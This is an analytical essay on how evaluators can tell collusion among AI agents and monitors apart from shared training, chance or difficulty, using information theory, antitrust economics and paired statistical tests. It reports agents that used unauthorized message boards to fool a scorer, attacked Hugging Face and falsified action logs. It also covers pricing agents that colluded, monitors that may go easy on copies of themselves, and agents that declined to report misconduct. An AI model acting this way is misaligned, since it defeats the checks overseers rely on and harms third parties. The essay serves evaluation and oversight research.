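total = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergistic

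Redundant information is available from either agent alone, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose two agents each write 0 or 1 to report whether a file is safe. If they write matching digits for a safe file and different digits for a dangerous one, and each digit is random on its own, then only the two digits together show whether the file is safe, so all the information is synergistic. If both agents instead write 0 for safe and 1 for dangerous, either digit is enough, so all the information is redundant.

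An ordinary correlation cannot make this distinction. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronized or cloned agents can supply only redundant information, so finding synergy would be evidence of something more than common training. However, the most obvious kind of collusion between monitors also produces redundant information. If two monitors agree to pass the same harmful actions, their verdicts match, and a search for synergy would not detect the collusion.

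The decomposition is also hard to calculate. Mutual information gives three equations for the four parts, so researchers have to add a definition of redundancy, and the available definitions conflict. A common one sets redundancy equal to the smaller of the two agents' individual contributions. Suppose two agents answer unrelated yes-or-no questions, and the outcome is the pair of answers. Each agent supplies one bit and the pair supplies two. Under this definition, one bit is redundant and one is synergistic, even though the agents are unconnected. A raw synergy score therefore means little without a suitable shuffled or simulated comparison. The number of parts also grows so quickly with the number of agents that a full decomposition is impractical for six or more, so researchers usually examine pairs or triplets. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not determine which parts, outcome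 or timescale to study.

### Dependence is not harm

Agents can do harm even when their choices are statistically independent. In the server experiment by Ezaki and colleagues, all nine agents chose the larger server and left two of eight possible jobs undone. An agent that always makes the same choice is independent of the others, because information about them doesn't help predict what it will do. This group's behavior therefore matches the independence baseline exactly.

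Ezaki and colleagues also calculated that a group of independent agents could complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, by each choosing the larger server with a probability of 74 percent. They then gave agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol a number without explaining what it was for. In some groups all nine agents received the same number, and in others each received a different one.

| Numbers | Requests to the larger server | Jobs completed |
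|---|---|---|
| None | 216 of 216 | 6.00 |
| Same number for the whole group | 160 of 216 | 5.12 |
| Different number for each agent | 158 of 216 | 7.25 |

In the last two rows, agents chose the larger server about 74 percent of the time, so independent choices would give about 7.4 jobs in both. Groups with different numbers came close to that. Groups with a common number fell more than two jobs short because their members reacted to it in the same way. In 17 of these 24 groups, everyone chose the larger server, and in the other seven, most agents chose the smaller one and overcrowded it. This dependence reduced the number of jobs, but it came entirely from a common cause.

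Dependence can also be useful. Nine agents that reliably sent seven requests to the larger server and two to the smaller would complete all eight jobs, while independent agents would average fewer. The target in Riedl's game likewise rewards agents that adjust to one another.

Even for monitors, less dependence does not always mean more safety. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on true and false claims and measured how often two models accepted the same false claim. They read each model's judgement either from its answers or by applying a simple classifier, called a probe, to its internal activity. At matched rates of acceptance, probes reduced joint errors from 13.3 to 9.1 percent of false claims because they were more accurate, but the errors were no less correlated.

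With one type of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint errors fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type, the correlation also fell, yet joint errors rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. This can happen because the formula for joint errors depends on accuracy as well as correlation, and a less correlated partner may also be less accurate.

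Measuring joint errors normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues found a partial substitute that works in live use. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error, whichever claim is false. The rate at which this happens is therefore a minimum for the rate of joint error. The check would miss two monitors that consistently told the same lie, because they would never contradict themselves.

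### One agent in place of a team

An evaluator can give a swarm's whole task to one agent, which avoids having to model the dependence between agents. No other agent can influence it, and the evaluator can compare its result with the team's. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) used this baseline to study safety. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and saving money.

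Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent writing a program with a team in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. They also ran a single agent with a reminder that it was responsible for safety, and used the range between the two single-agent results as their reference. When a team's instructions mention safety, comparing it with an unreminded agent would mix up the effect of teamwork with the effect of the reminder.

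The next table shows how far the ordinary team's safety score fell below that of the single agent without the reminder. In the hospital task, the score is the share of sepsis cases caught. In the second task, building a news recommender, it is the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Model | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points | 3 points |
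| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points | 12–17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points | 12–17 points |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 points | 12–17 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point | 12–17 points |

The transcripts suggest that the 59-point loss came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others, though it might look like sabotage. Team members were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it missed sick patients, and to fix the problem once they had noticed it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so they statistically explained 84 percent of it. In the recommender task, the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

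The 84 percent may be somewhat too high. Another model, which was given each program's final results, labelled the behaviours in the transcripts. It had to support every label with a quotation, but it may still have applied failure labels more readily to runs that ended badly.

The remedy makes collusion an even less likely explanation. The most reliable way to make a team as safe as a single agent was for the manager to write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of the safety of the whole program. Teams that did this were both more coordinated and safer than the ordinary ones. The harm came from too little coordination, but an evaluator who attributed the whole gap between a team and a single agent to collusion would conclude that there had been too much.

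A single agent also differs from a team in how much it knows. To help separate the two effects, Paliskara and colleagues also tested silent teams, in which each agent serves one user and cannot send messages. In the shared-budget task, silent teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7 percent of the best possible value. Allowing messages raised this to 30 percent, closing 23 points of the 57-point gap between silent teams and the single coordinator.

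At the clinic, where agents booked urgent appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded in 81.0 percent of cases without messages and 69.5 percent with messages in the same scenarios. Many agents with messages booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, so the lower success rate is not enough to show that they used messages to favour some patients. The silent agents were not fully independent, since they could read one another's notes on patients and see the same calendar.

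Agents can also ignore messages for an innocent reason, such as acting before they read them. In a task where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94 to 99 percent of completed team runs, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had seen the message in only 47 to 67 percent of runs, because it often finished the order before reading its messages.

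### Are shared weights part of the danger?

Many swarms consist of copies of one model, which share the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Researchers disagree in effect about whether to subtract the resulting similarity when measuring collusion. Suppose two monitors each miss 10 percent of harmful actions, and 5 percent of harmful actions get past both. The next table uses the error correlations that Gorbett and colleagues found for one type of probe to illustrate how subtracting the similarity changes the result.

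| What "acting separately" means | Error correlation | Predicted joint misses | Observed minus predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 1.0% | +4.0 points |
| Models from different families | 0.26 | 3.3% | +1.7 points |
| Models from the same family | 0.36 | 4.2% | +0.8 points |
| Copies that always give the same verdict | 1 | 10.0% | −5.0 points |

The case for subtracting the effects of shared training is that it is a common cause like any other. Copies that read the same record will tend to make the same choice, as the agents choosing a server did, and calling this collusion would count almost every swarm as colluding before its members had interacted. The distinction also matters in practice, because blocking messages can stop two agents from making an agreement but does not remove a blind spot that both acquired in training.

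The argument against using identical copies as the baseline is that a second monitor is useful only if it catches attacks the first one misses. Users suffer the same harm whether two monitors miss an attack by agreement or because they are copies. Yet against this baseline, the worst possible pair, whose second monitor adds no protection, shows no excess shared misses. A single-agent baseline has the same weakness. If every copy has learned the same harmful goal, an agent working alone will pursue it too, and subtracting its behaviour removes the harm from the measurement.

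There is little direct evidence on how much similarity comes from training. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compared two judges trained identically except for the random seed, which sets the random choices made during training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, versus an average of 0.24 between different models. Nearly identical training did not produce identical errors, and the correlation between different models was already more than half as high. That correlation could come from hard questions, similar training data across the industry, or both.

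The two positions partly answer different questions. Someone deciding whether to buy a second monitor needs to know how often both monitors would miss the same thing, and can sensibly compare that rate with the rate expected if their errors were independent. To find out whether two copies of a model worked together, an investigator needs to know what those copies would have done separately, and must subtract the similarity they would have shown anyway.

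But shared weights may also make it easier for copies to work together. A copy can predict its partner by considering what it would do in the partner's place, so two copies might settle on the same harmful policy without exchanging a message. In Riedl's game, where every agent in a group ran on the same model, the agents coordinated more closely on one measure when told to think about the others. If each copy believes it has a partner when the evaluator measures the baseline, the baseline already includes this kind of coordination, and subtracting it hides the coordination.

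An evaluator could test for this by giving a monitor the same cases twice, once as the only reviewer and once after telling it that a copy will review them too. If the monitor missed more in the second condition, the evaluator would know that it responds to having a partner but not why, since the programmers in the sepsis task also checked less when they worked in a team.

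## Judging conduct instead of outcomes

A baseline can show how much was lost, but not why. Some people therefore doubt that any number can identify collusion, and they look at how the agents behaved instead. They disagree about whether the sign of collusion is unwanted cooperation, secrecy, or the way agents reach and enforce an agreement.

### Cooperation that people do not want

A 2026 LessWrong post argues that collusion is just cooperation people don't like. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* similarly treats it as undesirable cooperation, and *Collusion*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's description of research it wants to fund, uses the phrase "undesired cooperation".

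The best argument for this view is that good and bad cooperation can have the same structure. Suppose a model tries to hack a data centre, and a monitor reports it to a human, who shuts the model down. The monitor and the human have cooperated at the model's expense. Foxabbott and colleagues' formal definition would cover this case unless somebody decides that the model's losses don't count. The post similarly argues that AI companies agreeing to slow down training would be doing much the same as a cartel that restricts output. Anyone who approves of the slowdown but condemns the cartel has to appeal to the dangers of AI, because the form of the agreements doesn't distinguish them.

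The post also recommends studying agents' ability to coordinate separately from their inclination to do so, because developers train agents to coordinate on large coding tasks, and agents can use the same skills where nobody wants them to.

This definition gives an evaluator nothing specific to look for. It also covers programmers who agree in good faith on a design that later fails, because they too have cooperated in a way that nobody wanted. Idowu and colleagues cite a narrower definition from research on human institutions, in which several actors together break prescribed rules to gain an advantage at others' expense. This excludes the programmers, but it works only if somebody has written rules that cover the case.

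### A secret agreement

A commenter on the post replied that dictionaries already clearly define collusion as a secret agreement. Unlike colluding agents, agents that divide up a coding task would readily tell an outsider what they are doing.

The commenter applied this to a monitor that has discovered something unflattering about another agent. The monitor can cooperate with the agent by keeping quiet, or with the agent's overseer by reporting what it found. Either choice helps one party and harms the other, but the monitor can tell the agent about the report, while an agreement to keep quiet works only if the overseer doesn't know about it. An evaluator can therefore use secrecy to distinguish the two cases without taking sides.

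According to the post, this criterion is useful for safety research. Humans are still more powerful than AI systems, so the most dangerous kinds of coordination would have to be secret. But secrecy alone does not make an agreement collusive. Few people would say that friends who plan a surprise birthday party have colluded.

### Agreement and punishment in antitrust

Antitrust law has dealt with this problem for more than a century. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, describes firms that communicate, adopt a collusive strategy and then charge high prices. US courts penalize only the communication. They interpret Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, as requiring an agreement, and they almost always want evidence that the firms communicated. A firm may legally raise its price in the hope that its competitors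 will follow.

Suppose a petrol station raises its price and the station across the road soon does the same. The first may have been inviting the second to collude, or both may have faced a higher wholesale price. Courts can't observe what the managers were thinking, so they look for messages between them. Harrington argued that, as a result, pricing programs that learn to collude without human involvement did not violate Section 1, and he proposed a way to make such collusion unlawful.

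His economic definition of collusion differs from the legal one. Under it, firms collude if each firm's strategy rewards the others for keeping prices high and punishes any that lower them. High prices alone don't qualify, because firms could also get them by persuading the government to impose a minimum price.

In Harrington's example, two firms can each charge a low or a high price. They earn 2 each if both charge the low price, which is the competitive outcome, and 4 each if both charge the high one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 6 and the other earns 1. Suppose both firms always charge the high price, so the collusion index is 1. The table shows two programs that would produce this result.

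| Program | Response if the rival undercuts | What the rival earns by continuing to undercut |
|---|---|---|
| Always charges the high price | Keeps charging the high price | 6 per period |
| Charges the high price until a firm undercuts, then the low price for good | Switches to the low price | 2 per period |

Only the second program is collusive under Harrington's definition. Sales records would not reveal the difference, because neither firm ever undercuts. An experimenter can tell the programs apart by forcing one firm to charge the low price and watching how the other responds.

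The punishment also has to be strong enough. A permanent switch to the low price deters any firm that values next period's profit at least half as much as this period's. Harrington also describes a milder rule, under which both firms charge the low price for one period and then return to the high one. With these payoffs, a firm that undercuts gains 2 and then loses 2 in the next period, so the milder rule is too weak to deter a firm that values later profit even slightly less than current profit.

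The legal and economic tests can give different results. The agents in *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* used an optional chat channel to set minimum prices in a simulated bidding market. One agent wrote to another, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle." Between human sellers, such a message would be strong evidence of an agreement, but Harrington's definition would also require evidence that the agents would punish anyone who broke it. The Claude and Gemini firms in Lee's simulated markets probably meet neither test, because they charged high prices without communicating and rarely retaliated against a rival that undercut them.

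### Two message boards at OpenAI

These definitions also apply to agents outside a market. In each of two incidents in 2026, OpenAI's agents used an improvised message board to work together against their developers' intentions.

The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, was the first to become public. In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark of hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but METR found that about 1,200 used an unauthorized message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. They were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work so that they could fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about the scorer.

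The other incident took place mainly in May and June, and collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* revealed it in September. Agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had to look up facts on the web in timed rounds. They asked for answers and pooled results in about 18,000 posts on a German wiki that had received only 20 edits in a decade. The researchers who found the posts believe that a different group of agents attacked Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the two incidents were unrelated.

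| Definition of collusion | Hugging Face | German wiki |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation that people do not want | Yes | Yes |
| Agreement kept secret from humans | Little evidence | Unclear |
| Agreement reached by communicating | Yes, for some agents | Probably, for some agents |
| Strategy of reward and punishment | Probably not | Unclear |

The first row is easy to fill in because the developers' intentions were clear. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in the hacking tasks, and the agents in the lookup tasks were supposed to read the internet without writing to it. The researchers who reported the wiki incident defined collusion as cooperation to gain an advantage on a task in a way the developers did not intend, which fits the incident well.

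Secrecy is harder to judge because people can fail to notice a channel that nobody is trying to hide. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) called the Hugging Face agents' board secret, and Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) used similar language about the wiki. METR scanned about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and found that the agents often thought about evading automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about evading humans. At least a fifth of the transcripts showed interest in falsifying the records of the agents' actions, and about 7 percent contained falsified entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. In the cases METR saw, the stated aim was always to trick the scorer. The clearest attempts to mislead people targeted outsiders, for example by giving malicious files harmless descriptions.

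The board therefore counts as secret only if deceiving a machine is enough. That should probably be enough when an overseer relies on automated checks, because a falsified record misleads the overseer too. Another commenter on the LessWrong post argued that agents that wanted to delete their logs must also have wanted to hide the board, since it repeated the logs' contents.

Anyone could read the wiki. When one agent noticed the site's administrator was deleting pages, it made a backup meant to last longer, which suggests it wanted to preserve the channel more than to hide it. Agents also impersonated the site's moderators, which looks more deceptive. The agents' reasoning is not public, so outsiders can't tell whom they meant to deceive.

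There was clearly some agreement among the Hugging Face agents, who assigned work to one another, accepted it and developed rules for vetoing risky actions. But many agents may have joined the attack for their own reasons. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model labelled 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, and only 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, a test that requires an agreement would cover some participants and miss others that did the same damage.

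Harrington's definition fits even less well. Agents usually shared discoveries even when doing so had no clear benefit to their own task, and some risked failing it to gather information for the others. Agents that were about to shut down also contributed, although nobody could reward or punish them afterwards. Agents sometimes pressured one another to keep promises, but the cooperation did not seem to depend on threats. The definition by Foxabbott and colleagues also fits poorly, because it requires every colluder to gain, and some of these agents gave up their own chance of success.

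### Honest reasoning behind high prices

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator might find a collusive plan there if the reasoning is accurate. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined whether models that collude also explain themselves less accurately.

The experiments simulated 300-round pricing markets, with nine models tested in two-firm markets and eight in three-firm markets. Every firm in a market used the same model. One version of the instructions told the agents to maximize long-run profit, and another added that a lower price might increase sales. The agents reasoned step by step before choosing each price.

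Lee and Park checked the agents' reasoning in two ways. To measure structural faithfulness, they compared what an agent claimed to be reacting to with what statistically predicted its prices. If an agent often refers to a rival's price, for example, past changes in that price should help predict the agent's own. To measure intent faithfulness, they compared how often the reasoning sounded competitive or cooperative with how often the agent priced below or above its rival's last price.

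The table shows the collusion index and structural faithfulness for five of the models. A faithfulness score of 1 would be a perfect match, but the two-firm and three-firm scores come from different methods and are not comparable.

| Model | Collusion index, two firms | Collusion index, three firms | Faithfulness, two firms | Faithfulness, three firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
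| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.20 | −1.57 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Lee and Park found no clear relationship between a model's index and its faithfulness. The correlation was −0.30 with two firms and 0.25 with three, and neither was statistically significant. If collusive models hid what they were doing, a higher index should go with lower faithfulness. GPT-5 gave the most accurate account of what it reacted to, yet earned well above the competitive profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest index in both markets, and its stated intentions matched its prices more closely than any other model's did.

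An agent can reason honestly and still set high prices, because faithfulness concerns only whether its account is accurate. If it writes that it will match its rival's high price to avoid a price war, and then does so, it has described its behaviour correctly. It also had no reason to hide this plan, since its instructions were to pursue profit and did not forbid matching prices.

The results don't support the stronger claim in the paper's subtitle, that monitoring a model's reasoning "cannot detect collusion". Lee and Park acknowledge that a regulator could have identified coordination from the Claude models' reasoning alone. None of the six open-source models used any cooperative language, and all except Mistral 7B earned less than the competitive profit on average. A simple search for cooperative language might therefore have worked fairly well, although using inaccurate reasoning as a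 warning sign failed.

The exact numbers should also be treated with caution. In one run with three firms, GPT-5's reasoning and its prices both showed all six possible links between firms. The paper's formula gives this a score of 1, but the paper reports 0.68. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched one link out of six, which should score 0.17, but the paper reports 0.26. A separate problem is that the intent measure counts two firms that both stay at the monopoly price as neutral, because neither price is higher than the other. Averages for the larger market are also uncertain, because each version of the instructions had only three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5's index under the profit instructions, for example, was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.69.

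Lee and Park also rely on the collusion index alone to identify collusion. Under a definition that requires a secret agreement, their markets might contain no collusion. One of their suggestions for further work is to present an agent with hypothetical moves by a rival and see whether its stated reasoning still holds, which is closer to Harrington's approach.

### How often innocent agents do the same

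Judging conduct still requires a baseline, because behaviour is evidence of collusion only if innocent agents show it less often. Suppose an evaluator searches the messages of 1,000 pairs of agents for suspicious wording, such as a request to keep something private. Twenty of the pairs are colluding, and the search flags 16 of them. The table shows how strongly a flag indicates collusion, depending on how often innocent pairs use the same wording.

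| Innocent pairs that use the wording | Innocent pairs flagged | Colluding pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs that are colluding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 16 | 62% |
| 5% | 49 | 16 | 25% |
| 20% | 196 | 16 | 8% |

The evaluator needs the percentage in the first column, and measuring it requires a set of pairs known to be innocent. Anwar and colleagues' objection to reference sets of innocent messages also applies here.

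When agents are supposed to be isolated, the normal rate of private messages is zero. This was the case for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so every message on the board was a departure from normal. When agents are allowed to talk privately, the number of messages shows little by itself, and even suspicious messages may have no effect. In Colosseum, a private channel made agents' conversations look more collusive without clearly changing who gained.

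The evaluator also needs a comparison to identify punishment. A seller that cares only about this period's profit may lower its price after a rival does, to win back customers. A price cut is evidence of punishment only if it is larger than that ordinary response, which the evaluator has to calculate from costs and demand. The conduct test then requires the same information as an equilibrium baseline.

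Omissions are the hardest conduct to interpret. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered reporting the others' behaviour to a human, and none of these agents did. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no easy way to do it, so they may not have agreed to stay silent. METR's transcripts covered only agents that had used the board, so they can't show whether agents working alone would have been more likely to report a problem. An evaluator could test this by leaving an exposed password where agents will find it, giving them a clear way to report it, and comparing how often agents with and without access to a board do so.

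The agents may have made no effort to hide from humans because no human was taking part in their tasks, so they had little reason to think about it. The scan could also have missed concealment. METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and about 5 percent of the agents in the incident ran on the same model. The model often adopted the agents' point of view uncritically, and METR could not rule out that it had missed stronger examples of concealment or misrepresented what it found. Investigators could measure how much such a scan misses by planting known examples of concealment in the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

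## Where the baselines disagree: one monitor, several verdicts

Suppose a monitor reviews 100 harmful actions by a copy of itself and catches 70. An evaluator wants to know whether the monitor is going easy on the copy, and calculates five baselines. This case and all its numbers, including later ones, are invented.

| Baseline | Expected catches | Monitor's 70 compared with it | Question it answers |
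|---|---|---|---|
| A perfect monitor | 100 | 30 fewer | How much harm gets through? |
| The same monitor on a different model's actions | 88 | 18 fewer | Does it do worse with its copy than with others? |
| Another model of similar skill on the same actions | 82 | 12 fewer | Would a replacement do better? |
| The same monitor with clues to authorship removed | 78 | 8 fewer | Does it matter that the monitor can tell who acted? |
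| An equilibrium model that charges for false alarms | 65 | 5 more | Is it as strict as its assumed payoffs would make it? |

The monitor behaves the same way in every row and the arithmetic is correct, but the verdicts range from a shortfall of 30 to a surplus of 5. People who disagree about whether this monitor is colluding may be answering different questions. Averaging the results doesn't help, because the average shortfall of 12.6 isn't the answer to any of those questions.

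Removing the clues to authorship comes closest to measuring what the evaluator wants to know, because it changes what the monitor can tell about its partner and leaves the harmful actions in place. But it also produces the smallest shortfall, which is the easiest to explain by chance.

### Could the difference be luck?

Suppose the evaluator used two separate sets of 100 actions, one with the clues and one without. The standard error of the difference between two catch rates, p₁ and p₂, is

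√( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

where n is the number of actions in each set. For rates of 70 and 78 percent, this is 6.2 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends about twice as far on either side, so the true shortfall could be anywhere from −4 to 20 points. The evaluator would need about 470 actions in each set to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of 8 points.

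Showing the monitor the same 100 actions in both conditions is more efficient. The results might look like this:

| | Caught without clues | Missed without clues |
|---|---|---|
| Caught with clues | 68 | 2 |
| Missed with clues | 10 | 20 |

The totals are still 70 and 78, but the evaluator can now see that the verdict changed on only 12 actions. If b is the number of new catches and c the number of new misses, the standard error is

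√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

or 3.4 points. The interval shrinks to between 1 and 15 points, which excludes zero.

Pairing helps because an action that is hard to recognize is usually hard in both conditions, so its difficulty cancels out. It helps much less if the monitor's verdicts vary a lot from run to run. With 20 new catches and 12 new misses, the difference would still be 8, but the interval would run from −3 to 19. Running the original condition twice would show how many verdicts change between identical runs.

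The evaluator can't make a paired comparison with a different model, because the two models take different actions. The interval for that 18-point shortfall runs from 7 to 29 points.

### How economists estimate prices without a cartel

Courts face a similar problem when a cartel's customers claim compensation, because someone has to estimate what they would have paid without the cartel. The European Commission (2011) wrote in draft guidance for courts that there is no single true value, only best estimates that rest on assumptions. Its example is a fictitious cartel of flour mills and a bakery that bought from one of them. Economists could estimate what the bakery would have paid without the cartel in several ways, and most of these have a counterpart for the monitor.

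| Method | Source of the cartel-free price | Counterpart for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison over time | The same market before or after the cartel | The same monitor with clues removed |
| Comparison across markets | A similar region or product outside the cartel | Another model, or another model's actions |
| Difference-in-differences | Both kinds of comparison together | The monitor's change in catch rate minus another model's |
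| Simulation | An economic model of the market | The equilibrium model |
| Cost-based estimate | Production costs plus a reasonable profit | No close counterpart |

No entry in this table corresponds to the perfect monitor. Spain's competition authority, the CNMC, points out in its *Guide for Quantifying Harm from Competition Law Infringements* (2023) that a market without an infringement is not necessarily perfectly competitive. For the same reason, the shortfall of 30 measures the harm that gets through but is a poor estimate of collusion.

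Prices also change for reasons unrelated to a cartel, so economists often use a regression, a statistical model that accounts for several influences at once. A typical one has the form

log(price) = constant + θ × cartel + effects of costs, demand and other factors + error

where "cartel" is 1 while the cartel operated and 0 otherwise. The number θ estimates the overcharge, the proportion by which the cartel raised prices. A value of 0.05 means that prices were about 5 percent higher than costs, demand and the other factors would predict.

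Even with good data, two experts can get very different answers. Europe's main truck manufacturers colluded on prices from 1997 to 2011, and Royal Mail and the telecoms company BT sued one of them, DAF. The Competition Appeal Tribunal (2023), a specialist UK court, heard from an economist on each side, and both used regressions on DAF's sales records.

| Estimate | Periods compared | Overcharge |
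|---|---|---|
| Buyers' expert | Before and during the cartel | 11.6% |
| Buyers' expert | During and after the cartel | 6.7% to 14.7%, depending on the truck |
| DAF's expert | Before, during and after the cartel | −0.7% to −0.5% |
| Tribunal | All the evidence | 5% |

The experts disagreed mainly about exchange rates, the 2008 financial crisis and trucks that met new emissions standards. The tribunal decided that no regression could resolve all these problems and that each expert's conclusions favoured his client. It chose 5 percent as a matter of judgement and declined to score the experts point by point because it thought scoring them that way would give a false impression of accuracy. In 2026, an Amsterdam court put the same cartel's overcharge at 7 percent in a case about roughly 60,000 trucks, according to *Trucks Cartels* (2026) by CDC, the company that brought the claim.

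The CNMC warns that automatically applying an average from earlier cases can cause significant errors. The tribunal cited a study for the European Commission that found a median overcharge of around 18 percent across many cartels, more than three times what the tribunal itself settled on for trucks. An evaluator would run the same risk by assuming that every monitor is as lenient towards its own work as the monitors in a published experiment.

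### Unable or unwilling?

One person may think the monitor missed 30 actions because they were hard to recognize, while another thinks it recognized them and let them through. A comparison with another model can't settle this, because two models with the same average skill may be good at different things. The monitor's own performance in other conditions is better evidence.

In the paired test, the monitor caught 10 of the 30 missed actions once the clues to authorship were gone. Any one of these catches could be luck, so the evaluator should show the monitor each action many times. If it catches an action in 18 of 20 attempts without the clues but in only 3 of 20 with them, it can clearly recognize the harm. Someone who blamed the miss on inability should then change their mind about that action, although they could still doubt that the monitor was protecting its copy on purpose.

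The other 20 actions need a different test. The evaluator could point the monitor to the suspicious line and ask what it does, or train the monitor on similar examples with the correct answers. If the monitor still doesn't identify the harm, someone who suspected coordination should consider inability more likely. Failure is weaker evidence than success, because a monitor can fail on purpose, even during training, but can't reliably succeed at something beyond its ability.

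### Alike or working together?

The monitor catches 88 of a different model's actions but only 70 of its copy's. It might be protecting the copy, the two might share a blind spot, or the copy's actions might be harder for any monitor to recognize. The evaluator can test the last explanation by giving both sets of actions to the comparison model, which seemed similarly skilled on a general coding test.

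| | Copy's actions | Different model's actions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | 70 | 88 | 18 |
| Comparison model | 82 | 94 | 12 |
| Difference | 12 | 6 | 6 |

The comparison model also does worse on the copy's actions, by 12 points. Subtracting this from the monitor's 18-point gap leaves a difference-in-differences of 6 points. The table also shows that the comparison model catches 6 more of the different model's actions than the monitor does, so the two were not as well matched as the evaluator thought. Half of the comparison model's 12-point lead on the copy's actions could therefore be due to greater skill.

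Economists who use this method have to assume that the two markets would have changed by the same amount without the cartel. Here, the evaluator has to assume that a harder set of actions reduces both models' catches by the same number. If it instead multiplies both models' misses by the same factor, the monitor no longer appears to have special trouble with its copy. The monitor misses 2.5 times as many of the copy's actions as of the different model's (30 against 12), while the comparison model misses 3 times as many (18 against 6). More data of the same kind wouldn't show which assumption is right, but tests on other authors would show how the two models' misses normally change with difficulty.

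Now suppose that a second monitor reviews the copy's actions and misses 20 of them. If the two monitors' errors are independent, they should both miss 0.3 × 0.2 × 100, or 6 actions. They actually both miss 14, which independent errors would produce only about once in 25,000 tests. But if all the misses fall in the harder 50 actions, the monitors' miss rates there are 60 and 40 percent, and the expected number of joint misses is 0.6 × 0.4 × 50, or 12. At least 14 joint misses would then occur by chance in about 19 percent of tests. More generally, if all the misses fall in h actions, then

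expected joint misses = 30 × 20 / h

and with h at 43 the expected number is already 14.

The evaluator can judge difficulty by using models outside the suspected pair, much as Khullar and colleagues chose programming tasks that a weaker model had failed to solve. If outside models find errors spread across most of the 100 actions, the 14 joint misses need an explanation other than difficulty. The pair may still share a blind spot that the outside models lack.

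The evaluator can test whether the monitors respond to having a partner by telling each one that it is the only reviewer. If joint misses then fall from 14 to 8, a shared blind spot can't explain the change, and someone who attributed the misses to similarity should accept that the monitors respond to having a partner. If joint misses stay at 14 when the monitors have no messages, no common history and no sign of a partner, someone who suspected coordination should put more weight on similarity.

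### What else did removing the clues change?

The evaluator hid who took each action by rewording it and putting it in a new conversation. Either step might have made the harm easier to see. The evaluator can check by making the same changes to the different model's actions, where the monitor has no copy to protect. If catches of those actions rise from 88 to 91, about 3 of the 8 points may come from the changes, which leaves 5 for authorship. If they rise to 96, the changes could explain all 8.

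Khullar and colleagues ruled out an effect of wording in the same way, by using their self-review prompts on other models' work. They also tried several neutral prompts, such as a request to judge fairly, and found only minor differences.

The corrected figure is less precise than the uncorrected one because it combines the sampling errors of two estimates. If the 8-point and 3-point changes each have a standard error of 3.4, the corrected figure of 5 has a standard error of 4.8. Its interval runs from −4 to 14 and so includes zero, which the interval for the uncorrected figure did not. Testing four times as many actions would halve the width of the corrected interval, which would then run from about 0 to 10 points.

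Editing can also remove too little. In the trucks case, prices after 2011 might still have been too high if the manufacturers had grown used to not competing. The Competition Appeal Tribunal accepted that a comparison with those years could still give a minimum estimate of the harm. Similarly, if the monitor still recognizes some of its copy's actions after editing, the authorship effect is probably larger than measured. The evaluator can test for this by showing the monitor pairs of edited actions and asking which one its copy took. A score near 50 percent would suggest that the clues are gone, though a monitor hiding its ability could also score 50 percent.

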